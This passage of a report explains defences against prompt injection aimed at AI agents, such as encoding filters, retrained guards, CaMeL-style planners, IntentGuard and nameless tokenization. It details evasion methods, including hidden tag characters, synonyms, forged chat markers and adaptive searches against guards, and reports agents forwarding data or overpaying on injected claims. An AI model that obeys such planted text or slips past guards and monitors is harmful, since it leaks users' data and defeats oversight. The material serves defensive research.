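Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts, each in plain form and in five encodings: shifted letters, reversed text, digits for letters, Base64 and binary. Across four tokenizers, 99.1% to 99.9% of the verdicts were correct. They chose the thresholds using the same prompts, so the results could be slightly worse on new ones.

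The published results don't include a false alarm rate, but the accuracy figures limit how high it can be. With the least accurate tokenizer, 99.4% of the filter's verdicts were correct for four of the encodings. If half of the prompts in each comparison were plain and every error was a false alarm, the filter flagged 1.2% of the plain prompts. The same calculation gives 0.4% for the most accurate tokenizer. The true rates are probably close to these limits, because accuracy was identical for four very different encodings. That would make sense if nearly all the errors came from the plain prompts, which were the same in each comparison. On 10,000 harmless messages, the charity would get roughly 40 to 120 false alarms.

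The false alarm rate would be much higher for mail in some other languages. Chinese and Arabic have few characters per token, as encoded text does, so the filter can mistake them for it. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest adding a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which splits single Chinese characters into several tokens and so reveals that the text isn't in the Latin alphabet. This prevents the false alarms, but they didn't test whether the method can detect encoded text in those languages.

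Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test invisible characters or homoglyphs either, and the average number of characters per token over a whole message is unlikely to reveal one split word. Suppose an email has 500 characters in 100 tokens, or 5 per token. A tag space inside "funding" might add one character and five tokens, which lowers the average only to about 4.8. To find short disguises, the filter can compute the average for five tokens at a time. Zychlinski and Kainan show one example but give no error rates, and reference numbers or web addresses might often cause false alarms. The method complements normalization because it can catch Base64, which none of the four cleaning steps decodes, while deleting ignorable characters restores the split word.

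### Synonyms

Neither method works against synonyms. "Urgent business capital approved" contains only ordinary keyboard characters, which NFKC never changes, and it takes no more tokens than any other English phrase. The toy filter scores it 2.8 both before and after cleaning, so the message still passes.

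## Can a better filter recognise a disguised attack?

Cleaning leaves "urgent business capital approved" unchanged, so to block it a filter has to treat "capital" as another word for "funding". Developers can train the filter on disguised examples, use a larger model to judge the text, paraphrase the text before checking it, or check many altered copies and take a vote. Each method depends on an assumption about the attack, and an attacker who knows the method can try to make that assumption false.

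### Training on disguised examples

Suppose training the toy filter on scam messages that contain "capital" raises the word's weight from 0.5 to 1.6. The disguised message's score rises from 2.8 to 3.9, so the filter blocks it. But the score of the harmless message "your urgent business trip to the capital is approved" rises by the same amount, also to 3.9, so the filter blocks that too. Training on disguises works only if future attacks resemble the training examples and harmless texts don't.

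Guard models do need some such training. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plain unsafe requests, but did much worse on versions altered by three jailbreak methods, including Base64. It proposes updating guards continually as new attacks appear, but guards could still miss a new disguise until they are updated.

Shire and Kim also trained three detectors of their own on the three character disguises in their test. These detectors caught 97% to 99% of new injections with the same disguises, but the most accurate one also flagged 31% of harmless prompts about security and related subjects from public collections. Raising the threshold wouldn't have fixed this, because the detector gave many harmless prompts high scores. In one training run, 32% of all the difficult harmless prompts scored at least 0.9. Training on additional harmless examples nearly eliminated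 false alarms on prompts the researchers had written, but not on those from the public collections.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes another approach, which is to train a guard to give similar scores to different wordings of the same text. A language model writes the paraphrases and checks that they keep the meaning, so developers don't have to list every disguise in advance. But consistent scores can still be wrong, as when a guard passes an attack whether it uses the word "funding" or "capital".

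### One retrained guard

Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tested a defence for Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter guard model from Mistral, against content that imitates the guard's own input. Before retraining, such content got past Shieldstral in 75% of attempts using harmful requests that it normally flagged.

Kanwat retrained the guard to score a whole text at least as high as its most harmful part. If f is the original guard's score, the target for a text c is

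target(c) = max(f(c), highest f of any part of c).

Harmless material around a harmful request should no longer lower the score. The bypass rate fell to 0.8–1.6% on variants that Kanwat kept out of the training data. False alarms on ordinary harmless texts stayed at about 5%.

Like the original, the retrained guard missed more than half of the harmful texts when they weren't disguised, so the low bypass rate applies only to the texts it caught in that form. The method's side effects were also worse on Llama Guard 3, where false alarms on harmless texts with a similar structure rose from 2.4% to 22.5%, and Kanwat doesn't know why.

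Kanwat then had a program search for ways past the retrained Shieldstral, using the guard's score to improve each attempt. It succeeded on 47 of 50 texts, whereas trying hundreds of prepared variants without using the score succeeded on only 4. The successful attempts mostly used arrangements that were rare in the training data. On 26 of the 47 texts, the program could also get past the guard by adding harmless text without any imitation, so the guard had a broader weakness than the one Kanwat had trained it to resist.

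### Using a larger judge

A larger judge should help if the filter fails because it understands less than the agent. *StepShield* (2026) compared an LLM judge with pattern-matching rules at detecting harmful steps taken by agents. The judge caught 95.4% of them, with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. The rules caught 86% but flagged 78% of the harmless steps.

But a judge that understands more isn't necessarily harder to mislead. Kanwat also tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters that reasons about a written policy before answering. With the most effective kind of imitation, the guard missed all 113 harmful texts that it normally flagged. A judge has to read the attacker's text to assess it, so the text can interfere with the assessment.

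### Paraphrasing the text first

An operator can have a language model rewrite each message before the filter checks it. This assumes that rewriting removes the disguise and keeps the meaning. The model would probably correct "fund1ng" to "funding", which character cleaning didn't do. It might also change "capital" to "funding", but it could just as easily do the reverse.

As with cleaned text, the agent has to receive the same paraphrased version as the filter. The paraphraser may get account numbers and names wrong. It also reads the attacker's instructions and may follow them.

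The evidence for paraphrasing is mixed. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found that its effect differed greatly between the two models tested. Attacks on one of them, Mistral 7B, may even have become more successful, but the sample was too small to be sure. An increase is plausible because paraphrasing that makes a muddled attack clearer to the filter also makes it clearer to the model.

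### Voting over altered copies

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, introduced a method that can guarantee the same verdict after certain synonym swaps. The software makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces words with synonyms, and has the classifier check each copy. The majority decides. *CluCERT* (2025) writes this kind of vote as

g(w) = the verdict c with the highest P[f(T(w)) = c],

where w is the original text, T(w) is a randomly altered copy, and f is the ordinary classifier.

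Suppose the toy filter's software treats "funding", "financing" and "capital" as synonyms, with weights of 1.6, 1.4 and 0.5. The other words in the message add up to 2.3, so the three versions score 3.9, 3.7 and 2.8. If the software picks one version at random for each copy, the filter blocks two-thirds of the copies whichever word the sender used, so replacing "funding" with "capital" doesn't help the sender evade the filter.

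The guarantee is only that the verdict won't change, even if it is wrong. If "financing" had a weight of 0.6 instead of 1.4, two-thirds of the copies would pass, and the vote would let through every version of the message, including the plain one. An attacker can also choose a word that isn't in the software's synonym list.

A different kind of vote covers any replacement word. The software hides most of the words in each copy and keeps a random selection of k out of n. If the attacker replaces r words, a copy that keeps none of them is the same as it would have been without the attack. The chance that a copy keeps at least one replaced word is

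Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. If the filter blocks a share p of the original's copies, it must block at least p − Δ of the altered text's copies. The verdict is certain to remain "block" as long as p − Δ is more than one half.

Take an email of 100 words, copies that keep 10 words each, and a filter that blocks 90% of the original's copies.

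| Words replaced | Δ | Copies certain to be blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 48% |
| More than 90 | 1 | none |

The guarantee covers four replacements, whichever words the attacker chooses. With five, the filter may still block the email, but it isn't guaranteed to. A free rewrite can replace nearly every word, so Δ approaches 1 and the guarantee disappears. The rewrite can also add words or change their order, which the calculation doesn't allow for.

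Keeping more words in each copy makes an attack easier for the filter to recognise but weakens the guarantee. If each copy keeps 50 of the 100 words, replacing a single word gives Δ = 0.5, so the calculation gives no guarantee. With only 10 words per copy, the filter has to recognise an attack from a few scattered words, and blocking 90% of such copies would be hard.

*Text-CRS* (2023) sets the limit by how far substitutions move the words' embeddings instead of by how many words they replace. Its guarantee covers larger changes when the vote on the original text is more lopsided, but it also ends at a fixed distance.

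Checking many copies takes more computation, but a small sample is weak evidence. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) calculate in *Breaking the Assumptions* that, even if every copy checked gets the same verdict, at least six are needed to show with 95% confidence that most possible copies would get that verdict too.

They also tested several of these defences on 100 jailbreak prompts in fluent language. In this test, the voting methods compared the answers a model gave to the altered copies, rather than a filter's verdicts on them. The table shows average attack success across six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

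| Defence | What it assumes about the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| Change random characters and vote | A few changed characters will break it | 15.2% |
| Hide words, have a model restore them, and vote | Restoring the text removes it | 10.7% |
| Paraphrase and vote | Paraphrasing breaks it | 16.0% |
| Delete endings of different lengths and check what remains | It is in an added ending | 13.2% |
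| Flag statistically unusual text | It looks unusual | 11.5% |

The small differences between these averages mean little. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, so the baseline depends entirely on the other two. The check for unusual text never flagged anything, yet the attack success rate on one model, Phi-4, fell from 24% without a defence to 11% with the check. The check can't have caused that drop, so some of the other changes may also come from differences between test runs.

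Pratap and colleagues point out that many of these methods were designed for attacks that add a machine-made string of odd characters, which a few edits can ruin. The methods did no better because a request in ordinary prose usually keeps its meaning when someone changes a few letters or paraphrases it.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

The jailbreaks in that test came from public sources, and nobody had adapted them to the defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests make defences look much better than they are. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises the attack after seeing each result.

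The researchers attacked 12 published defences this way, and most of their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The defences' original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Four of the defences were filters. ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor each let more than 90% of attacks succeed, and PIGuard let 71% succeed. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter could only have blocked them by flagging many harmless messages too.

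Training the agent model itself on known attacks didn't solve the problem either. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded 2% of the time in a standard test and 96% after the researchers adapted them. Nasr and colleagues say this kind of training gives meaningful protection only if developers keep generating stronger attacks during training, and even then only against similar attacks.

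In a competition, more than 500 participants collectively broke every defence in a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares the combined efforts of many people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical attacker would do better than the search.

The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by giving its program plenty of computing power and the filter's score as well as its verdict. A stranger who emails the charity may see neither the score nor the verdict, unless the charity uses a filter that the stranger can download and practise on. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who probably send much of the hostile mail that a small charity receives.

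Later work mostly supports the case for adaptive testing. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low attack success rates in fixed tests, including PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, had attack success rates of up to 50% once the attacker could adapt. One reason, according to the paper, is that these defences judge each piece of text without checking whether the resulting action serves the user's task. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeed more often as the attacking model becomes more capable.

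*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to stop a model from revealing secrets, using more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked the answers before users saw them allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That is encouraging, but the code only had to check for a known secret, while the charity's filter has to recognise harmful requests that may be new.

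A fair test also has to measure how much a defence burdens the user. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence's rules, then reporting how often attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much processing the defence adds. Several promising results come from tests that don't meet this standard. Oblakov and colleagues, for example, didn't run adaptive attacks on HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

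### Ten thousand alarms for 95 attacks

Suppose a filter checks a million texts, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless texts. It therefore flags 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless texts, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,094 alarms is real. If a person needs a minute to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 168 hours, or four working weeks.

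The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

ab / (ab + f(1 − b)),

where a is the share of attacks that the filter catches, b is the share of texts that are attacks, and f is the false alarm rate. When b is very small, the result depends mostly on f.

Now suppose that attackers start using a disguise that lowers detection to 60%.

| | 95% detection | 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
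| Attacks caught | 95 | 60 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total alarms | 10,094 | 10,059 |
| Alarms to check for each attack found | 106 | 168 |

Missed attacks rise eightfold, but total alarms fall by only 0.3%, so someone watching the daily alarm count would hardly notice. The operator could lower the filter's threshold to catch more disguised attacks, but if that raised the false alarm rate to 5%, the filter would flag about 50,000 harmless texts.

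Real guards can do much worse than this example. *PromptShield* (2025) found that the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught only 12.8% of injections at a false alarm rate of about 1%. Among the million texts, it would catch about 13 attacks and raise about 10,300 false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) argues that researchers should judge detectors for agents at low false alarm rates like this one.

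A high share of harmful texts in a test can make a filter look far more useful than it would be in practice. In *StepShield*, 8.1% of the steps were harmful, and about 60% of the LLM judge's alarms were correct. If only one step in 10,000 were harmful, as in the example, about one in 590 of the same judge's alarms would be correct.

Reducing false alarms therefore matters more than catching the last few attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example in which one interaction in 1,000 is an attack and the defence stops 90% of them. With a false alarm rate of 1%, only 8.3% of its interventions stop a real attack. With a rate of 0.1%, the share rises to 47.4%.

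The paper also suggests checking only important decisions, where attacks make up a larger share. Suppose 10,000 of the million texts lead to a payment or an outgoing email, and these include 80 of the 100 attacks. The original filter would catch 76 of those 80 and raise about 99 false alarms, which a person could check in three hours. The other 20 attacks would go unchecked, but they couldn't trigger a payment or an outgoing email.

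### What the impossibility proofs assume

Some researchers have asked whether any filter could be reliable, however well its developers train it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start with programs. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable, so no filter can correctly classify all the code a model might write. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, as the researchers acknowledge. A cautious filter could still block every program it can't assess, but it would also block a lot of harmless code.

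Their next argument applies to texts of limited length. Suppose a filter sees only a model's answers, and it allows "sunny" but forbids "funding". A user tells the model to swap the two words. If the model then answers "sunny", the filter allows it, and the user knows it means "funding". Any allowed text could stand for a forbidden one under some code, so a filter that must block forbidden meanings in every possible code has to block every text if it forbids any.

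This proof assumes that the user can decode the answer, that the model can apply any reversible code exactly, and that the filter doesn't know the code. Models often make mistakes with complicated codes, although being able to run programs helps. A filter that also reads the user's request might detect the instruction to swap the words, and Glukhov and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover such filters.

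A user can also divide a forbidden request into harmless parts, ask for each one in a separate conversation, and combine the answers. A filter that checks each answer separately can't detect what the user will do with it. But the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, which may be the hardest part of the task.

Checking a whole conversation doesn't necessarily solve this. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor on jailbreaks spread over four messages, and it flagged only about 12% of the successful ones. They had to choose the monitor's alarm rule themselves, so a different rule might do better.

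Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that are much faster than the model they protect. Their proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The answer is

r^(2^t) mod n.

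The puzzle's setter knows the two primes, p and q, whose product is n, and can use them as a shortcut. For example, let p = 7, q = 11, n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to square 2 ten times. The setter divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates the answer, 2⁴ = 16. With huge primes and a large t, everyone else needs a long time, and more computers don't speed up the squaring.

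In the proof, the attacker encrypts an instruction with the puzzle's answer. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random data, and the attacker uses this data to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the data from the words, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, and follows the instruction. A filter with much less time can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

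The proof requires that such puzzles exist, that harmless prompts vary enough to hide the data, and that the model is built to decode these prompts. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, not that GPT-6 Astra or any other current model works this way. Ball and colleagues accept that the model is contrived but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real thefts. Their point is a fair warning to anyone who promises perfect security, but it is little help in judging the risk from today's phishing emails.

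They also prove that a filter that rewrites prompts can fail if the hidden data survives every edit the filter is allowed to make. A paraphraser with more freedom might destroy the data, but it would also be more likely to change the treasurer's request. Another proof covers filters that check answers, even those with more computing power than the model. It assumes that the harm in an answer depends on a calculation that the filter can't finish in time.

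These proofs rule out certain guarantees, but they don't predict how often a practical filter will fail, against synonyms or otherwise, or show that an attacker could easily find a text that gets through. An operator can also avoid some of their assumptions. For example, Ball and colleagues' main theorem doesn't cover a judge as powerful as the agent, although they ask why anyone who distrusts the agent should trust such a judge. Their results also don't cover filters that can examine the model's internal workings.

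*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter of that kind for Anthropic's Claude models. A small classifier called a linear probe reads the model's internal activity as it answers, and a separate language model is the second stage. Testers found no single jailbreak that could get answers to all eight test questions at even half the detail of an unprotected model. This doesn't rule out jailbreaks that work on some of the questions, and the test didn't involve instructions hidden in an agent's mail. But the filter refused only 0.05% of real users' queries, which would mean 500 refusals in a million queries, compared with about 10,000 false alarms in the charity's example.

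## What protects an agent when the filter fails?

Some disguised emails will get past any filter, so an operator also needs protections that work when nobody has recognised the attack. The operator can limit what the agent may do, have the user confirm any serious action, keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses what to do, and track where each piece of data came from.

Suppose the charity's agent is again summarising the morning's email, and the stranger has used tag characters to hide the request to forward the bank letter. No software removes the characters, the filter passes the message, and the model would follow the hidden request. The agent still has to take several steps before the letter leaves the charity.

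| Step in the attack | Protection | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The model that controls the tools reads the email | Separate models | A second model, which has no tools, reads the email instead |
| The agent opens the bank letter | Few permissions | The agent may read the inbox but not the charity's files |
| The agent requests the sending of the letter | Few permissions | The agent has no permission to send mail |
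| The software checks the request | Tracking of data | The address came from a stranger and the letter is private, so the software refuses |
| The software is about to send the letter | Confirmation | The treasurer sees the address and the attachment, and says no |

Any one of these would protect the letter, whether the stranger disguised the request or wrote it in plain English.

### Permissions and confirmation

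An agent that summarises mail only needs permission to read the inbox. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf, so removing either ability helps protect the agent.

But the treasurer probably wants an agent that answers mail too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an injected instruction can make it send private data in an ordinary-looking message. The operator can write narrower rules, such as allowing the agent to attach files only to emails to the charity's accountant. Progent, which *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists among existing defences, applies fixed rules of this kind to tool calls.

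A confirmation requirement lets an agent keep a risky permission but stops it from using that permission without approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of a policy that tells the model when to stop and ask, for example before a purchase. The tests used realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely. The table shows the failure rates.

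| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with the policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped the older model a lot, especially with payments. It made little difference to Astra and none to data leaks, which are the charity's concern here.

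The policy is also only text in the model's prompt, so a model that obeys the stranger's hidden line might skip the question. Building the question into the software that sends the mail is safer. Even then, a treasurer who has approved fifty harmless emails may approve the next one without reading the address.

Claude Code now uses a classifier by default to block potentially dangerous tool calls, alongside a check on incoming text. The classifier is another filter and can miss things, but a disguise in a stranger's email doesn't normally carry over to the tool call, because the call has to give a working address and the name of a real file.

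### A planner that never reads the email

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that has the tools and one that reads untrusted text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this idea, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). A planning model receives only the treasurer's request and writes a short program before the software opens any email. For the morning summary, the program might be:

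```
emails  = read_inbox("today")
summary = reader("Summarise anything about funding", emails)
show_to_treasurer(summary)
```

The `reader` is the second model, which has no tools. CaMeL's software runs the program line by line and stores the reader's answer under the name `summary`, without showing it to the planner. The stranger's hidden line can change the summary, but it can't add a fourth line to the program to send the bank letter.

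In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may affect which branch of the program runs, if the planner wrote several, but it can't create a new branch. The guarantee comes from the structure of the system, so it holds even if the reader obeys every instruction in the untrusted text.

It doesn't protect the data that passes through the program. Suppose the treasurer asks the agent to answer the stranger's email using some private notes. The program must then include a line that sends a reply. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a case like this, in which the reader obeys an injected instruction and copies the notes into the reply. The program then sends them, even though the attacker hasn't added a tool call.

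CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions. The reader had access to the private notes, so its reply carries the notes' tag, and the software blocks it from being sent to a stranger.

The tags also block honest replies, because the software can't detect whether the reader used the notes. A refusal can also leak the notes if the attacker can see the refused request in full, for instance in an error message. The software can avoid this by showing only which tool it refused to run.

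Addresses cause a similar difficulty. In an example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an agent takes the sender's address from an email to reply to it. The injected instruction fails to change the subject or the body, and the right message goes out, but the address is still tagged "untrusted". A rule against sending mail to untrusted addresses would stop the bank letter, but it would also stop the charity from answering anyone new.

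### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks, each of which a coordinating agent divided among specialised agents. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. The researchers set no rules about tagged data, so the fixed program alone caused these drops, and rules that block replies would add to them.

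*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger loss of usefulness on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Progent completed 59 of those tasks but let at least 20 attacks through. The comparison used adapted versions of both systems, so some of CaMeL's failures on harmless tasks may be due to the adaptation.

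One reason for the losses is that the planner has to write code for information it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can open a file, look at its layout and decide what to do next. CaMeL's planner needs the layout in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add an output description to every tool.

The problem grows when an agent works by clicking on a screen, because the planner has to foresee what might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the average program for such tasks had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. More branches also give an attacker more choices to influence.

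### Successors in 2026

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several work together. Suppose one of the charity's agents reads mail and another sends messages. The first agent's planner never receives the stranger's text, but its program may paste the summary into a request to the second agent. The second agent treats that request as coming from its user, so its planner receives the stranger's instruction and can write a program that carries it out.

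The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into instructions, which must not depend on anything a tool returned, and data, which the receiving planner can refer to by name but can't read.

In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. In the other test, which had 112 tasks, multi-CaMeL's completion rate was on average 3.2 points lower than ordinary CaMeL's, and less than one point lower with the two strongest models.

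GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks without any version of CaMeL. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from that result, because the attacks weren't adaptive. Multi-CaMeL's record of zero successful attacks has better support, since there is an argument for why an injected instruction can't reach a planner.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the planner's program before any of it runs. The operator states a rule, such as "never send money to an untrusted recipient", and CaMeLoT examines every path through the program for violations. If it finds one, it sends the planner a description of the problem, and the planner can try again. The check treats loops cautiously, so it can reject some safe programs.

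*Twin Agent* (2026) gives up the fixed program to keep more of the agent's usefulness. An exploring agent reads the untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent that can act. The operator can tighten security by allowing fewer or shorter hints. Attacks succeeded much less often in its tests, but the design has no formal guarantee, and even a short hint can carry a harmful instruction such as "forward the bank letter".

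### Tracing the instructions a model means to follow

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes IntentGuard, a system that monitors what an agent's model intends to do without changing the agent's design. It works with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. IntentGuard supplies the first words of the reasoning so that the model continues by listing the instructions it is going to follow. When the reasoning ends, IntentGuard makes the model revise the list.

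IntentGuard then compares the words of each instruction with successive stretches of the prompt to find where it came from. If an instruction matches part of the stranger's email, the software either warns the treasurer or blanks out that part and runs the model again. A sentence that looks like an order raises an alarm only if the model's plan includes following it.

The table shows results against the strongest attack Kang and colleagues tried, in which another language model kept revising the injection to get past the defence.

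| Model and test | Attack success, no defence | With IntentGuard | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | With IntentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AgentDojo | 72.3% | 9.2% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, AgentDojo | 73.1% | 10.4% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, Mind2Web (web tasks) | 100% | 8.5% | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B, Mind2Web | 72.6% | 10.9% | 74.0% | 74.5% |

IntentGuard raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. With so few tasks, that result alone doesn't rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

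The method depends on the model accurately listing the instructions it intends to follow. Kang and colleagues compared these lists with what Qwen3-32B did under attack. In 10.9% of cases, the model followed an instruction it hadn't listed. It followed about 30% of all the instructions, so more than a third of those it followed were missing from the list. The count includes the user's own instructions, so it is an imperfect measure of missed attacks.

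These tests didn't examine another problem that disguised text could cause. If the stranger's instruction is in tag characters and the model lists it in ordinary letters, the two versions have no words in common. IntentGuard treats any instruction it can't trace to untrusted text as legitimate, so it might let this one through. Deleting invisible characters first would prevent that, but a translated or encoded instruction could cause the same mismatch.

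### Text that poses as a system message

Reserved tokens in a model's prompt mark where the operator's instructions end, where the user's message starts and which text came from a tool. The makers of open models publish the strings that produce these markers. If a stranger puts one of these strings in an email, the tokenizer will normally convert it into the real marker, and the model may then treat the text after it as a new message from the operator.

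*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) checked the tokenizers of 256 popular open models and found that markers could be forged in all of them. Developers often recommend a setting that stops the tokenizer from converting text into markers, but 56.6% of the tokenizers still allowed forgery with it on. The setting often misses the markers for tool calls and tool results, which agents depend on.

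With nameless tokenization, the software inserts the real markers directly by number and converts everyone's text with a copy of the tokenizer that has no entry for those markers. A marker typed in an email therefore reaches the model as ordinary characters.

Nameless tokenization also works against disguised markers. Yang and colleagues made 16,415 altered versions of markers with zero-width characters, full-width letters, changed capitals and similar tricks. With standard tokenizers, 27.3% still produced a real marker, and 5.1% did so with the recommended setting. With nameless tokenization, it was impossible for any of them to produce one.

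The effect on actual attacks was much smaller. The next table gives the same injected instruction's average success rate after different forged markers.

| How the instruction arrived | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Without a marker | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| As a forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |
| As a forged user message | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| As a forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |

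The models responded strongly to anything that looked like the start of a new message. Even misspelled markers, which no tokenizer would convert, worked 93.0% of the time. The forged system message succeeded more often under the defence, because without the real marker the instruction becomes part of the user's own message, where these models were more willing to follow it.

Nameless tokenization helps more when the operator also tells the model to treat the user's message as data. Given that direction, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed only 4.1% of the instructions that had no marker, but 98.3% of those in a forged user message. Nameless tokenization reduced this rate from 98.3% to 50.0%. It had almost no effect on ordinary work, where accuracy was 88.9% with it and 89.1% without it.

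### When every action is permitted

An attacker can sometimes do harm without a forbidden action. The stranger could use the hidden line to tell the reader to put a false phone number in the summary, and the treasurer might then call it. Kang and colleagues note that systems like CaMeL offer little protection against this, because the program runs as planned.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, studied the same weakness in shopping agents. They used AP2, a payment protocol that produces a signed record of the user's request, the cart's contents and the payment. They added one false claim, containing no instruction, to a product's description, for example that the shop no longer sells the cheaper model and has replaced it with a more expensive one.

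Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, then chose the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials. Across 17 Google models, the rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. GPT-5.5 chose it 41.1% of the time. Claude Opus 5 chose it only 1.2% of the time, partly because it often offered to check the claim with the shop.

Louck and colleagues built their own checks on the signed records to reject any cart in which a price has changed or an extra item has appeared. The checks rejected none of the 68 carts that the false statements had produced, because each cart contained a real product at its advertised price.

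Louck and colleagues also tested a rule that makes the agent ask the user to confirm whenever it picks a product more expensive than the cheapest suitable one. The rule caught all 68 attacks, since an attacker normally wants to sell the more expensive item. On 24 honest requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, the agent asked unnecessarily in all 16 cases where the user hadn't given a budget, and in none of the 8 where the user had. Louck and colleagues add that the rule helps only if people read the question before they approve.

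When users pasted the sentence into a chat with Google's own consumer assistant, it failed in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the sentence, the two most effective wordings each worked in 12 out of 12 trials. If a filter explains the difference, it was checking the user's input but not the retrieved content.

### Injection results from Anthropic and OpenAI

These protections matter less if the model rarely follows injected instructions. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The benchmark consists of about 1,800 attacks from public competitions, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models.

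| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not stated in the text | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not stated in the text | 27.0% |

The two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable because the sets of attacks differed slightly. Also, Anthropic ran its models without protections specific to prompt injection, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on.

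Even a 0.1% success rate can matter, because an attacker can send the same email to many people. If it reached a thousand agents, it would succeed about once. Attackers can also keep trying for longer than the benchmark allows. VentureBeat reports that when an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, controlled a screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded within 200 attempts. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

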